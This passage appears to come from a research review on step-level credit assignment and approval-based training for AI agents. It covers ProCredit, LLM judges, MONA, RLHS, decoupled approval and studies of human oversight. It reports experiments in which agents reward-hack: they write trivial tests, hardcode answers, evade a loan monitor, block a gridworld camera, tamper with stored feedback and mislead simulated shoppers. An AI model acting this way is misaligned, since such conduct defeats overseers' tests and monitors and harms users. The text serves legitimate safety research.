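One of Qian and colleagues' examples shows how credit from outcomes can go to the wrong step. In two attempts, an agent had to buy a youth-size green shirt for under $40. In the first, it searched with the right price limit and eventually succeeded. In the second, it searched for shirts between $40 and $50 and failed. GraphGPO scored the two searches equally, while weighted milestones favoured the first, which Qian and colleagues count as a correction. But both searches listed the same $16.99 shirt, and the agent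 opened it both times. In the failed attempt, it then bought the shirt without selecting the youth fit, which looks like the actual mistake and is probably what a person reading the log would have faulted.

### Credit from checks that the work has passed

Software tasks often come with a list of checks that decide success. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, run these checks after every step during training. If $\Phi_t$ is the fraction of checks that pass after step $t$, the step's progress reward is

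$$r_t = 0.5\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}).$$

Each step is then credited with the final reward plus all the progress still to come,

$$G_t = R + 0.5\,(\Phi_T - \Phi_{t-1}),$$

minus the average of $G$ over all steps of all attempts at the task. To this ProCredit adds a GRPO-style comparison of whole attempts, using a score that includes final progress.

Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a request to move a wake-up alarm and switch off two others. The request has three checks. The table gives the total credit for each step in three attempts.

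| Step | Attempt A: reads the list, then stops | Attempt B: misses one alarm | Attempt C: succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the list of alarms | −1.44 | −0.69 | +1.96 |
| Change the wake-up time | | −0.69 | +1.96 |
| Switch off the Gym alarm | | −0.85 | +1.80 |
| Switch off the Work alarm | | | +1.63 |
| Declare the task complete | −1.44 | −1.02 | +1.46 |

GRPO would treat A and B alike, since both fail. ProCredit gives more credit to B, and within B it gives more credit to the steps that led to progress than to the premature declaration. When Ma and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters, 55% of the groups in which every attempt failed contained such differences in progress. With a 9-billion-parameter model, the figure was 39%.

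The experiments used three model sizes on AppWorld, with three training runs for each method. The figures are the percentage of tasks completed on the test set whose apps also appeared in training.

| Model size (parameters) | GRPO | Best outcome-only method | GRPO with final progress added to the score | ProCredit | ProCredit with $\gamma = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 66.3 | 67.5 | 65.4 | 71.5 | 68.5 |
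| 9 billion | 72.8 | 77.0 | 74.8 | 78.2 | 68.2 |
| 35 billion | 75.0 | 78.5 | 76.4 | 78.7 | 65.1 |

Rewarding only final progress helped inconsistently, so most of the gain came from crediting progress at the step where it happened. ProCredit's lead over the best outcome-only method almost disappeared for the largest model, which fails less often and so has less to learn from partial success. On a test set that included unfamiliar apps, ProCredit led GRPO by 6.5, 3.1 and 1.4 points. It also led by 2 to 4 points in a second environment, ToolSandbox, though that evaluation had only 21 tasks.

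Discounting did more harm than any other change. With $\gamma = 0.95$, each extra step cuts the credit that earlier steps receive for later rewards by 5%, regardless of what the extra step accomplishes. The 9-billion-parameter agent learned to finish hard tasks in 24 steps instead of 31, and its success on them fell from 19% to 10%. With the largest model and the same progress rewards, GiGPO reached only 57% with the discount and 74% without it, so the discount explains most of GiGPO's low score.

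This kind of credit can fail to penalize actions the agent can't undo. Ma and colleagues measure progress only with checks that fail at the start. A check that the agent has left other data alone would pass at the start, so it would count towards the final reward but not towards progress. If every attempt in a group fails anyway, deleting unrelated files doesn't reduce the agent's credit.

### Steps that only gather information

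Reading the list of alarms passes no check, so its progress reward is zero. ProCredit still credits such steps because $G_t$ includes all later rewards. In the table, reading the list gets the same credit as the step after it.

The query's credit depends entirely on what happens after it, which is why the same query gets −1.44, −0.69 and +1.96. Averaged over many attempts, the credit approaches the query's action value under the agent's policy. But within one attempt, ProCredit cannot distinguish queries the agent needed from those it didn't. If attempt C had read the list five times before changing anything, all five readings would get the same credit.

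An approver has to make this distinction before seeing the answer to the query. Suppose a fault is in file A with probability 0.6 and in file B with probability 0.4, and a patch to the right file always works. If the agent patches A immediately, it succeeds with probability 0.6. It could first read a log that names the faulty file. Say that it follows the log with probability $q$ and otherwise patches A anyway. Its chance of success is then

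$$0.6 + 0.4q,$$

so at $q = 0.8$ reading the log raises the chance from 0.6 to 0.92. To credit the query, the approver has to know that the agent is uncertain, that some possible answer would change what it should do, and that the agent will act on that answer. If the fault is certainly in A, or the agent never follows its logs, the query is worth nothing.

The approver also has to know what the agent remembers. Fan et al. and Qian et al. gave their agents only the two most recent steps. An agent that has lost the answer may need to read the log again, even if the second reading looks useless to an approver who can see the whole record.

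A good query can look wasteful in hindsight. Six times in ten, file A appears in the log, and the agent does what it would have done without the query. Querying was just as good a decision in those cases, but a reviewer who sees only that nothing changed may mark it down.

### Credit from a judge

A judge can score a step without waiting for a check to pass or for another attempt to reach the same state. Earlier judges for agents had to be specially trained. Fan and colleagues describe Web-Shepherd as trained on annotated records of web browsing and AgentPRM on the "promise and progress" of each step, which correspond roughly to action value and advantage. Developers have used both to check or guide an agent's actions. Fan and colleagues instead used an existing commercial model, without adapting it, during the agent's training. This model answers yes-or-no questions with a probability.

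For each step the judge receives the task, the first observation and a log of the whole attempt. In ALFWorld, the question is whether the step made progress towards completing the task, considering everything earlier in the log. The instructions count as progress a first visit to a place that could hold a needed object, picking up such an object, or using the right appliance on it. Repeats, actions without effect and pointless returns don't count. The judge's probability $p$ then becomes a credit,

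$$c = \frac{p - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 0.1)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps of all attempts at the task. The training program adds $c$, multiplied by a weight, to the advantage from the final results. This is a myopic use of the score.

The table shows success rates before and after Fan and colleagues added the judge's credit to each method.

| Base method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, unfamiliar rooms | WebShop |
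|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% → 90.0% | 63.7% → 92.9% | 59.1% → 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% → 91.3% | 86.6% → 93.5% | 66.1% → 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% → 94.0% | 88.3% → 93.6% | 73.8% → 75.9% |

The gains over GRPO in ALFWorld are far larger than the variation between runs, and the 95% interval for the gain in unfamiliar rooms is 23 to 35 points. The gains over GiGPO and GraphGPO are smaller and less certain, particularly in WebShop. Most of the WebShop evaluation goals also appeared in training, but the judge raised GRPO from 69.2% to 77.0% on goals the agents had never trained on. That comparison uses one run with the judge and one without.

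To test whether any step score would work, Fan and colleagues replaced the judge with a rule that accepted every valid action that had an effect and wasn't a repeat. After 60 rounds of training, the agent solved 5% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms, compared with 26% for plain GRPO and 83% with the judge. It had learned to look around, check its inventory and examine things, all of which satisfy the rule. An approver who asks only whether a step is harmless and does something risks the same result. Rewording the judge's question lowered the success rate to 77%, and reducing the credit's weight to 0.3 left it almost unchanged at 84%.

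On WebShop, training on the judge's scores taught the agent to browse instead of buy. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so the judge gave purchases an average score of 0.08 and searches 0.46. Both scores were reasonable, but in a pilot run, purchases fell from 39 to 23 in 128 attempts within three rounds. Fan and colleagues solved this by comparing purchases only with purchases and searches only with searches, and using the final result to train the choice between the two. A human approver could cause the same drift by correctly rejecting an agent's early attempts to finish.

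### Where the judge and the outcome disagree

The judge can see in the last line of the log whether the attempt succeeded, so its scores are hindsight feedback and might simply repeat the result. In ALFWorld, the scores depended more on the kind of step, which explained 39% of their variation, than on the outcome, which explained 7%. In groups where all eight attempts failed, steps in which the agent went somewhere new, opened something or handled an object made up 21% of all steps but 93% of the top tenth by credit. An approver can likewise find useful steps in a failed attempt.

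The outcome has more influence in WebShop, where the judge is told to use it. If the final purchase was right, the judge must assume the agent opened the right product and selected the right options. A search counts only if the agent then opened one of its results. In one pair of attempts at the same task, opening and buying the product scored above 0.9 when the attempt succeeded and below 0.1 when it failed. The products were different, so the scores may be correct, but a person approving each click would have had to recognise the right product without knowing the outcome.

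Luck affects the scores too. The ALFWorld instructions give credit for searching any new place that could hold the object, but in one successful attempt the agent's fruitless searches received less credit than the step that found the potato. First visits averaged between 0.4 and 0.5, while arriving where a needed pen or kettle lay scored above 0.8. If the agent had no reason to prefer one cupboard to another, these decisions were equally good, and a foresight approver would have had to score them equally. No run in the ablation hid both the later log and the outcome from the judge, so the ablation does not show how much of the gain would remain if the judge had to score each step before seeing what followed.

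The experiments show why researchers use a machine to score each step. One ALFWorld training run contained about 480,000 steps, which an automated judge scored for less than $20. A person who took five seconds per step would need about 670 hours.

### Scores from AI feedback and value functions

An earlier study, *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024), compared a judge's scores directly with values. The researchers showed language models pairs of observations from games, web tasks and robot control, and asked which one in each pair showed more progress towards the goal. They fitted a score to the answers and used it as the agent's reward. In a small maze with a locked door, the score rose when the agent picked up the key and again when it opened the door, so the agent learned much faster than it did with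 a reward only at the goal.

The scores also correlated with the agent's value function, more strongly than the environment's own reward did. The correlation was higher for value functions from late in training than from early on. In Wordle, where Klissarov and colleagues could calculate the values of a near-optimal player, the scores correlated almost perfectly with those values. The models were asked about progress, but their scores were apparently close to a forecast of how a competent player would do.

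In earlier work on the game NetHack, Klissarov and others divided the score for an observation by the cube of the number of times the agent had seen it in that episode. Their stated purpose was to encourage exploration, but the division also limits what an agent can gain by circling. A second visit earns an eighth as much as the first and a third visit a twenty-seventh, so even endless returns add only about 20% to the first visit's score.

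Fan and colleagues' 2026 results provide a partial test. They did not compare the scores with a value function, but they recorded how the scores changed as the agent improved. The number of steps the agent spent looking around without purpose fell from 1,359 in the first round of training to 6 in the seventeenth. Yet the average score for going to a new place barely moved (0.48 and 0.45), and the score for picking something up stayed at 0.37. If the judge's scores measured advantages under the agent's current policy, the scores for good steps should fall as those steps become normal. The averages cover different situations in the two rounds, so this is weak evidence, but it fits a judge that scores every step against a fixed standard of competent behaviour.

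## Training experiments in which approval replaces outcomes

The experiments on long tasks always added the judge's credit to a reward for the final result. Without that reward, the agent can learn only what the approver foresees. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested training without it at Google DeepMind. The paper's senior author, Rohin Shah, had defended approval in the 2020 exchange with Richard Ngo.

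In *reward hacking*, an agent earns a high reward for behaviour its designer doesn't want. A chatbot can do this in a single step by flattering its user. Other hacks need at least two steps that increase the reward only when combined, such as disabling a monitor and then doing what the monitor would have stopped. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is meant to prevent multi-step hacks even when nobody can recognise them.

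### What the agent maximises

In each state, MONA trains the agent to choose the action

$$\arg\max_a\,[\,r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\,],$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward from the task and $r^A$ is the approver's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. Later rewards do not count, so this is a myopic learner. Formally, it is the method of Cheng and colleagues with $\lambda = 0$ and an approver in place of the heuristic.

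The approver may take as long as necessary, consult other people or ask the agent to explain itself. But the approval must not depend on what the action led to, which rules out the rollout labels used in mathematics.

Farquhar and colleagues analyse the agent's incentives with a causal influence diagram, a graph with arrows from each decision to the things it affects. An agent has a *control incentive* over something if a path runs from its decision, through that thing, to a reward that counts in training. With ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state and reward. With MONA, they run only through the state that the action produces and the reward and approval for that action. Training therefore gives the agent no reason to prepare a later hack, but still gives it a reason to mislead the approver about the current step.

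The theorem describes what training encourages, but does not guarantee how the agent will behave. The agent may have learned bad behavior before this training, or may happen to reach a state from which a hack takes only one more step.

### Writing tests and judging loans

In one experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct. The code's reward was the fraction of these tests it passed, minus a penalty for length. This reward had ten times the weight of the test rating. Farquhar and colleagues used the same rewards for ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the tests with the code's later reward.

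The invented numbers below show why this matters.

| Tests the agent writes | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| One trivial test, ten times | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

Ordinary training favours the higher total, and so the trivial test. MONA compares only 0.09 with 0.08 and favours the varied tests.

After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the agent was repeating one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The ordinarily trained agent earned more reward than the MONA agent but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The results were similar across ten runs of each method.

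In the table, only a margin of 0.01 stops the MONA agent from writing trivial tests. Daniel Filan raised this point in a June 2025 interview with David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper. If the rating measured only correctness, trivial tests would score as well as varied ones. Lindner replied that the rating model probably also scored comprehensive tests slightly higher, much as a person would find ten identical tests odd. Without that difference, he expected the agent to keep writing normal tests, as it did initially, but the team had not run that experiment. It therefore helps if an approver finds the better step at least slightly more promising, but they don't have to recognise a hack.

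The agent also sometimes wrote code that listed the expected answer for each test. This hack takes only one step, so MONA does not address it. The length penalty was meant to discourage it.

In the loan experiment, the agent could evade its monitor. The agent summarised a made-up loan application, and the monitor, another model, penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. The agent then accepted or rejected the application using only its summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision received a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

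With ordinary training, the agent scored above the 0.4 limit and received almost no penalties from the monitor. Changing only the stated nationality sharply reduced its reward, which shows that nationality was influencing its decisions. The MONA agent scored close to the limit, and changing the nationality made no difference.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded references to nationality. The results were similar, probably because the model tended not to mention nationality even before training. The loan result therefore shows that cutting the link to later rewards helps, but it provides little evidence about the value of the approver's foresight.

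### How good the foresight has to be

The third experiment tested foresight directly. In Camera Dropbox, an agent on a 4 by 4 grid is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each move, with a limit of 50 moves. If it first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole. The total penalty for moves never exceeds 0.5, so this hack always earns more than the intended behaviour.

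Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval as the value function of a policy that solves the task as intended, plus random noise. They also varied the number of steps, $M$, over which the agent planned. Setting $M = 1$ gives MONA, and planning over the whole task gives ordinary reinforcement learning.

With noiseless approval, the MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped. Hacking became more common as the horizon grew. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task. Even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon at which the agent performed well without hacking.

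The size of the rewards helps explain why noise was so harmful to an agent with a short horizon. A move in the wrong direction leads to two extra moves, which reduce the total reward by 0.02. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is five times as large, so the wrong direction will often receive higher approval. Planning several steps ahead helps because the agent can then reach the real reward of 1, which is large compared with the noise.

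Sun and colleagues' bound also showed that a longer horizon makes up for poor forecasts, but it assumed that the reward was correct. In Camera Dropbox the reward is wrong, so planning further ahead makes the agent less vulnerable to errors in the approver's forecasts but more vulnerable to errors in the designer's reward. The best horizon depends on how many steps the hack takes. In a version where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, it could plan further ahead before hacking appeared. Designers won't usually know how many steps a hack takes, and Farquhar and colleagues advise a cautious estimate.

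A shorter horizon can also improve performance. In one constructed example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead loses 91.

With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided hacking better than it did with very noisy approval.

The results for longer horizons may partly reflect how the agent counted approval. Farquhar and colleagues' general formula counts approval once, at the end of the horizon, but they say the gridworld program adds approval to the reward at every step. With $M$ above 1, that would count the same expected success more than once.

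The researchers also trained neural networks on this task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from their published data that, by the end of training, the ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9%. In another test, the researchers started with an agent that always hacked. MONA trained it to stop about as quickly as it trained a new agent, so MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the hack.

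### Approval from a trained model

Heath, an independent researcher, replaced the calculated approval with approval from a trained model. One classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to hacking, and the approval was the first probability minus the second. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases.

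This doesn't show that learned approval is safe. Heath trained the agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack. The classifiers had also learned from examples of hacking, whereas MONA is meant for cases where the approver may not know what the hack looks like.

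### When the approval comes from rollouts

In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried replacing the approver's guess with a measurement. After the agent wrote its summary, a frozen model (one that did not change during training) read it and made the decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent was still myopic, so training gave it no incentive to help its later self.

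The unwanted strategy returned anyway, as the agent quickly learned to write summaries that made the frozen model's decisions depend on nationality. The rollouts had measured the action value accurately, but the reward favoured the wrong behaviour. An approver who only predicts whether a summary looks useful for a fair decision has no reason to reward this strategy unless they can see that it earns a higher reward.

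Approval can depend on outcomes to different degrees. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce it, here in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| How the approver arrives at a score | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help them finish the task themselves | Good steps that they could not follow up get no credit |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | Good steps whose use they cannot see get no credit |
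| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a hack and report only that the reward will be high |
| Finishes the task themselves, in reality or a simulator | The agent can steer them into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Most of the incentives of ordinary training return |
| Lets the agent finish in reality | This is ordinary training |

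Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in the test-writing and loan experiments. In the software task, an approver who assumed they would continue the work themselves approved tests that the agent would then ignore. The first method is therefore safer against hacks but can do worse at the task.

### The case for judging in hindsight

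In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue for the opposite approach. People who rate an answer before they know its results rely on beliefs that the answer itself may have shaped. An agent trained on such ratings learns to raise people's expectations, whether or not the results are good.

Let $z$ be what a person believes after talking to the agent, and let $U(s,z)$ be the benefit they can expect if the world is really in state $s$ and they act on those beliefs. The foresight and hindsight values are

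$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(z)}[U(s,z)] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}[U(s,z)].$$

In the foresight value, $s$ comes from the person's beliefs, $b(z)$, which the agent can influence, whereas in the hindsight value it comes from a simulator's beliefs, $w$, which the agent's answer does not affect.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the one on offer has it with probability 0.3. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. If the agent claims that the television definitely has 8K, the customer buys it and expects a benefit of 1, but the true expected benefit is $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$. If the agent admits that it doesn't know, the customer buys nothing and gets 0. The false claim therefore gets a higher rating than the honest answer in foresight, but a lower one on average in hindsight.

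In RLHS (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), a language model plays the customer, decides what to buy, sees a simulated result and only then gives feedback. Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and courses. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. True utility was −1 if the product failed the customer's requirement, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and otherwise the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid. The table shows shopping results for a model with 7 billion parameters, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

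| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction before the result | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, with a 70-billion-parameter simulator | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| Hindsight, with the chatbot's own model as the simulator | 0.49 | +0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback left its simulated customers almost completely satisfied, but it usually led them to bad purchases. Using even a weak simulator corrected most of this problem, as the theory predicts, because the chatbot could not influence the simulator's errors.

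Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots based on a different model, with 100 people for each kind of training. Participants gave one rating before they learned whether their purchase met the requirement and another afterwards. Buyers could then return the item.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
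| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before they knew the results, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, so a designer relying on these ratings would have had no reason to choose the one that served people better. However, all the training feedback came from a language model, and people took part only in the tests. In a separate check on ten scenarios, the model's choice of the better store always matched the human participants' majority choice.

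Hindsight feedback can also miss problems, because customers in most of the experiments learned only about the product they had bought. In one example, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot recommended one for $950 and didn't mention a suitable one for $770. The $950 dishwasher met the customer's requirement, so feedback based on that result would not have revealed the omission. Liang and colleagues also caution that a simple simulation may not capture long, multi-stage processes.

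### Which results can the approver trust?

Farquhar and colleagues respond that the hack Liang and colleagues address, in which a model tells people what they want to hear, takes a single step, whereas hindsight feedback can bring back multi-step hacks. They cite their own frozen-model experiment as an example. For future systems that exceed human abilities, they consider it safer to use foresight and to deal with single-step hacks by other means, such as giving approvers better tools for checking each step.

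The two experiments differ in whether the measured result was what the designer wanted. In the shopping task it was, because nothing the chatbot says can change whether a television has 8K resolution. In the loan task it was not, because the measured result rewarded the use of nationality. Neither group tested its method in the other's situation.

Both failures can occur in the software task. An agent can promise to use its test and then ignore the test. A foresight approver may believe the promise, but a hindsight approver will see that the agent broke it. An agent can also write a test that any patch will pass. If the only result available is whether the patch passes that test, a hindsight approver will approve the test, while a foresight approver may notice that it checks almost nothing.

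### When the agent can alter the approval

An agent may also interfere with the record of the approval. Suppose that, in the software task, it can edit the file that stores its scores so that every new score is increased by 5. If the approver's score for that edit arrives after the edit is made, it is increased too. Myopia does not prevent this, because the agent benefits in the same step.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, propose separating the action the agent takes from the one the approver judges. In each state, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks for approval of the other, $k$, and training uses only the approval for $k$. If tampering adds an amount $c$ to whatever score arrives, the average update is

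$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f(s,k) + c)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(k \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(k \mid s)}\right],$$

where $f(s,k)$ is the true approval. Because $c$ does not depend on $k$, it cancels, just as an approver's leniency does in COACH. The cancellation fails if tampering raises the scores of some actions more than others.

An approver who answers before the agent acts gets the same protection, because any tampering comes too late to affect the verdict. Decoupling protects training even if the approver answers later, but it leaves the action the agent carries out unreviewed, so the approver cannot stop a harmful step.

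Uesato and colleagues tested training on approval instead of outcomes in a three-dimensional game where the agent collected apples and could move the blocks that stored its feedback. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so it could forecast them much better than most approvers could.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
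| Ordinary rewards with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Myopic approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled myopic approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from myopic approval. Agents trained this way tampered when they came across the blocks but did not seek them out. Decoupling lowered the tampering rate to that of an agent with nothing to gain from tampering. The detector failed because the agent learned to evade it. For most methods, the results are averages of only two runs.

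### Good steps that nobody foresees

When training relies on foresight, the agent does not learn good steps that the approver fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which top players thought was a mistake until the game was over. They think it would be difficult or impossible to train an agent with MONA to produce such a move.

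In the software task, suppose the agent could rewrite a module in an unfamiliar way that succeeds with probability 0.95, but the approver forecasts 0.3. The agent will patch the module immediately instead, because patching gets an approval of 0.6. With ordinary training, the agent would discover that the rewrite is better after a few successful trials. Under MONA, those trials don't change the agent's preference, because the next rewrite gets 0.3 again. If the approver learns from the trials and raises the forecast, the agent can benefit, but the approval then depends more on outcomes.

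The agent can still become better at the task than the approver, because an agent that follows accurate forecasts of an expert's continuation does at least as well as the expert. This result does not apply to the rewrite, because the forecasts for it are inaccurate.

None of the three MONA experiments measures how much performance MONA gives up. In the programming task, the unforeseen strategy was worthless. In the other two experiments, the unforeseen strategy earned a higher score only by doing what the designers did not want. Measuring the lost performance would require an experiment with good unforeseen steps as well as bad ones.

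In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to monitor the systems of the time more closely for reward hacking rather than use MONA. But they warned against using a monitor's verdicts as a reward in ordinary training, since the agent may learn to evade the monitor. They saw a use for MONA where developers could not tolerate even rare hidden failures and did not trust their monitor to catch them all.

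## Studies of human foresight and records of real approvals

An agent trained on foresight approval learns only the good steps that its approver recognises in advance. Psychologists have measured how far ahead people plan and how they judge decisions. More recently, researchers have observed people supervising coding and web agents, and developers have published figures on how often users approve, reject or interrupt the agents' actions.

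### How far ahead people plan

Board games let researchers estimate how many moves ahead a person thinks. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a relative of noughts and crosses in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The researchers fitted a model to each person's moves. The model scores a position by counting patterns of pieces, explores the most promising continuations and drops moves that score badly. It also misses some patterns at random, to imitate human oversights. The model's *planning depth* is the length of the line of play it rates best, counting both players' moves.

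The estimated planning depth was usually between four and six moves. Thirty people played five sessions against a computer, and their depth grew by about one move. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess. In the model, deeper planning accounted for 36 of those points and overlooking less accounted for 46. The players did not get better at scoring positions. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, depth grew by a similar amount over 100 games. They also got better at scoring positions, though they started out worse at it.

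The increase in depth is better established than the depth itself. Participants' own accounts and some earlier studies suggest lower numbers, and the model plans only the first few moves concretely. It also tends to keep searching after it has settled on a move, and a version that stops sooner gives lower estimates. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) places the study in a long debate about whether expertise comes mostly from looking ahead or from recognising patterns. The two may be connected, since van Opheusden and colleagues found that better players were also better at reconstructing relevant patterns from memory. Recognising those patterns quickly would leave more time to look ahead.

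In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. They planned about 0.6 of a move further ahead with 20 seconds than with 5, but they did not play better. According to the model, this is because they overlooked more patterns when they had more time. An approver who gets an extra ten seconds per step may likewise look further ahead without judging better.

Six moves is short compared with an agent's run. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent Claude Code, found that each user prompt led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. An approver who cannot look that far ahead has to bootstrap, judging a step by how promising the situation looks a few steps later. Branching is also a problem, because a player who drops every move that looks bad at first will miss a win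 that begins with one. An approver who did the same would miss the unfamiliar rewrite in the software task.

The game leaves out a difficulty that approvers face. They cannot safely assume that the agent will continue in the best way, whereas a player can assume that the opponent wants to win and plan for the opponent's best replies.

### Delays and known results

Other experiments have studied how people learn when results are delayed. In a 2008 study, Wai-Tat Fu and John Anderson had people make several choices before finding out the result. When a second memory task kept participants busy, they learned the last choices faster than the first, as expected if credit spreads backwards from the result. Without the extra task, they learned the first choices faster, apparently by remembering the sequence. Matthew Walsh and Anderson later recorded brain activity in a two-step task. They found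 a response resembling a temporal-difference error when participants reached an intermediate state that usually led to failure, before the failure itself.

People can thus learn from delayed results in short, repeated tasks, but they do worse when earlier actions are still taking effect. In John Sterman's 1989 experiment, participants managed stock in a simulated supply chain where orders took several weeks to arrive. They paid too little attention to what they had already ordered, so they ordered too much and built up large surpluses. An approver could make the same mistake by approving a second repair before the first has had time to work.

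Knowing the result causes a different error. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described decisions made under uncertainty, such as whether to perform a risky operation, and told participants how each had turned out. Participants rated the same decision as better when it had turned out well, even though they knew everything the decision-maker knew. An approver who gives hindsight feedback may therefore blame an agent for writing and using a test when the fix fails through bad luck. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, hindsight feedback produced better shopping advice, but bad results there usually reflected bad advice.

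### What people miss in an agent's work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about supervising a coding agent. Thirty-six people each completed six Python tasks with an agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a defect that the checks did not detect. Participants could read and run the code, question the agent and write their own tests. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

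They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. For 34 of the 43 they did not fix, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost the same whether or not they had fixed the defect.

| Situation | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|
| Beginners (6 people) | 17% |
| Intermediate programmers (23 people) | 39% |
| Advanced programmers (7 people) | 57% |
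| First round of three tasks | 28% |
| Second round, after seeing the results of the first | 51% |
| Immediately after a task with a visible failure | 50% |
| After a visible failure and then a correct task | 9% |

Programming skill helped, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The last two rows suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful only briefly. They are based on only 24 and 11 tasks, though, and detection ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for this variation and the difference remained, but a larger study could easily change its size.

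Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Part of the difference is the time the repair took. Participants' confidence did not distinguish successes from failures, but their ratings of their own thoroughness did to some extent. Among the 16 who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, the average thoroughness rating was 0.93 points higher for the task with the fix. In an approval system, asking people how carefully they checked might therefore be more informative than asking how sure they are.

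These participants examined finished code, which is easier than approving a step before it runs. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a similar problem from three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but important errors in a detailed display of the agent's actions. A new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

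Approvers also need to know how the agent will continue, and new users may not know this. Some first-time users in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) thought they had to give an agent a task one step at a time. They entered only the first step, and the agent treated it as the whole task. In the virtual-dog study, by contrast, participants had watched the dog's behaviour before they judged it.

### Finding the step that lost the task

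People who read the log of a failed run and mark the decisive mistake are assigning credit. Until recently, researchers could compare such labels only with other people's labels. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, compared the labels with measured success rates.

They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. At many points in each run, they rebuilt the state of the computer, had the agent repeatedly continue from there with the steps it had left, and counted how often it succeeded. They averaged 331 of these continuations per run. The success rate at each point estimates the value of that state under the agent's own policy. When an action has a predictable result, the change in value from one step to the next equals the action's advantage.

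Four language models read the complete runs and marked the first mistake in each. Only 7 of their 162 labels marked the step where the value dropped most. Shen and colleagues tested 95 different labelled steps, and at 64 of them the measured success rate did not fall at all. Noise may have hidden some real drops. With 16 rollouts on each side of a step, when the true success rate falls from 0.35 to 0.25, the measured rate shows no fall about one time in three. But noise cannot explain why so few labels matched the largest drop.

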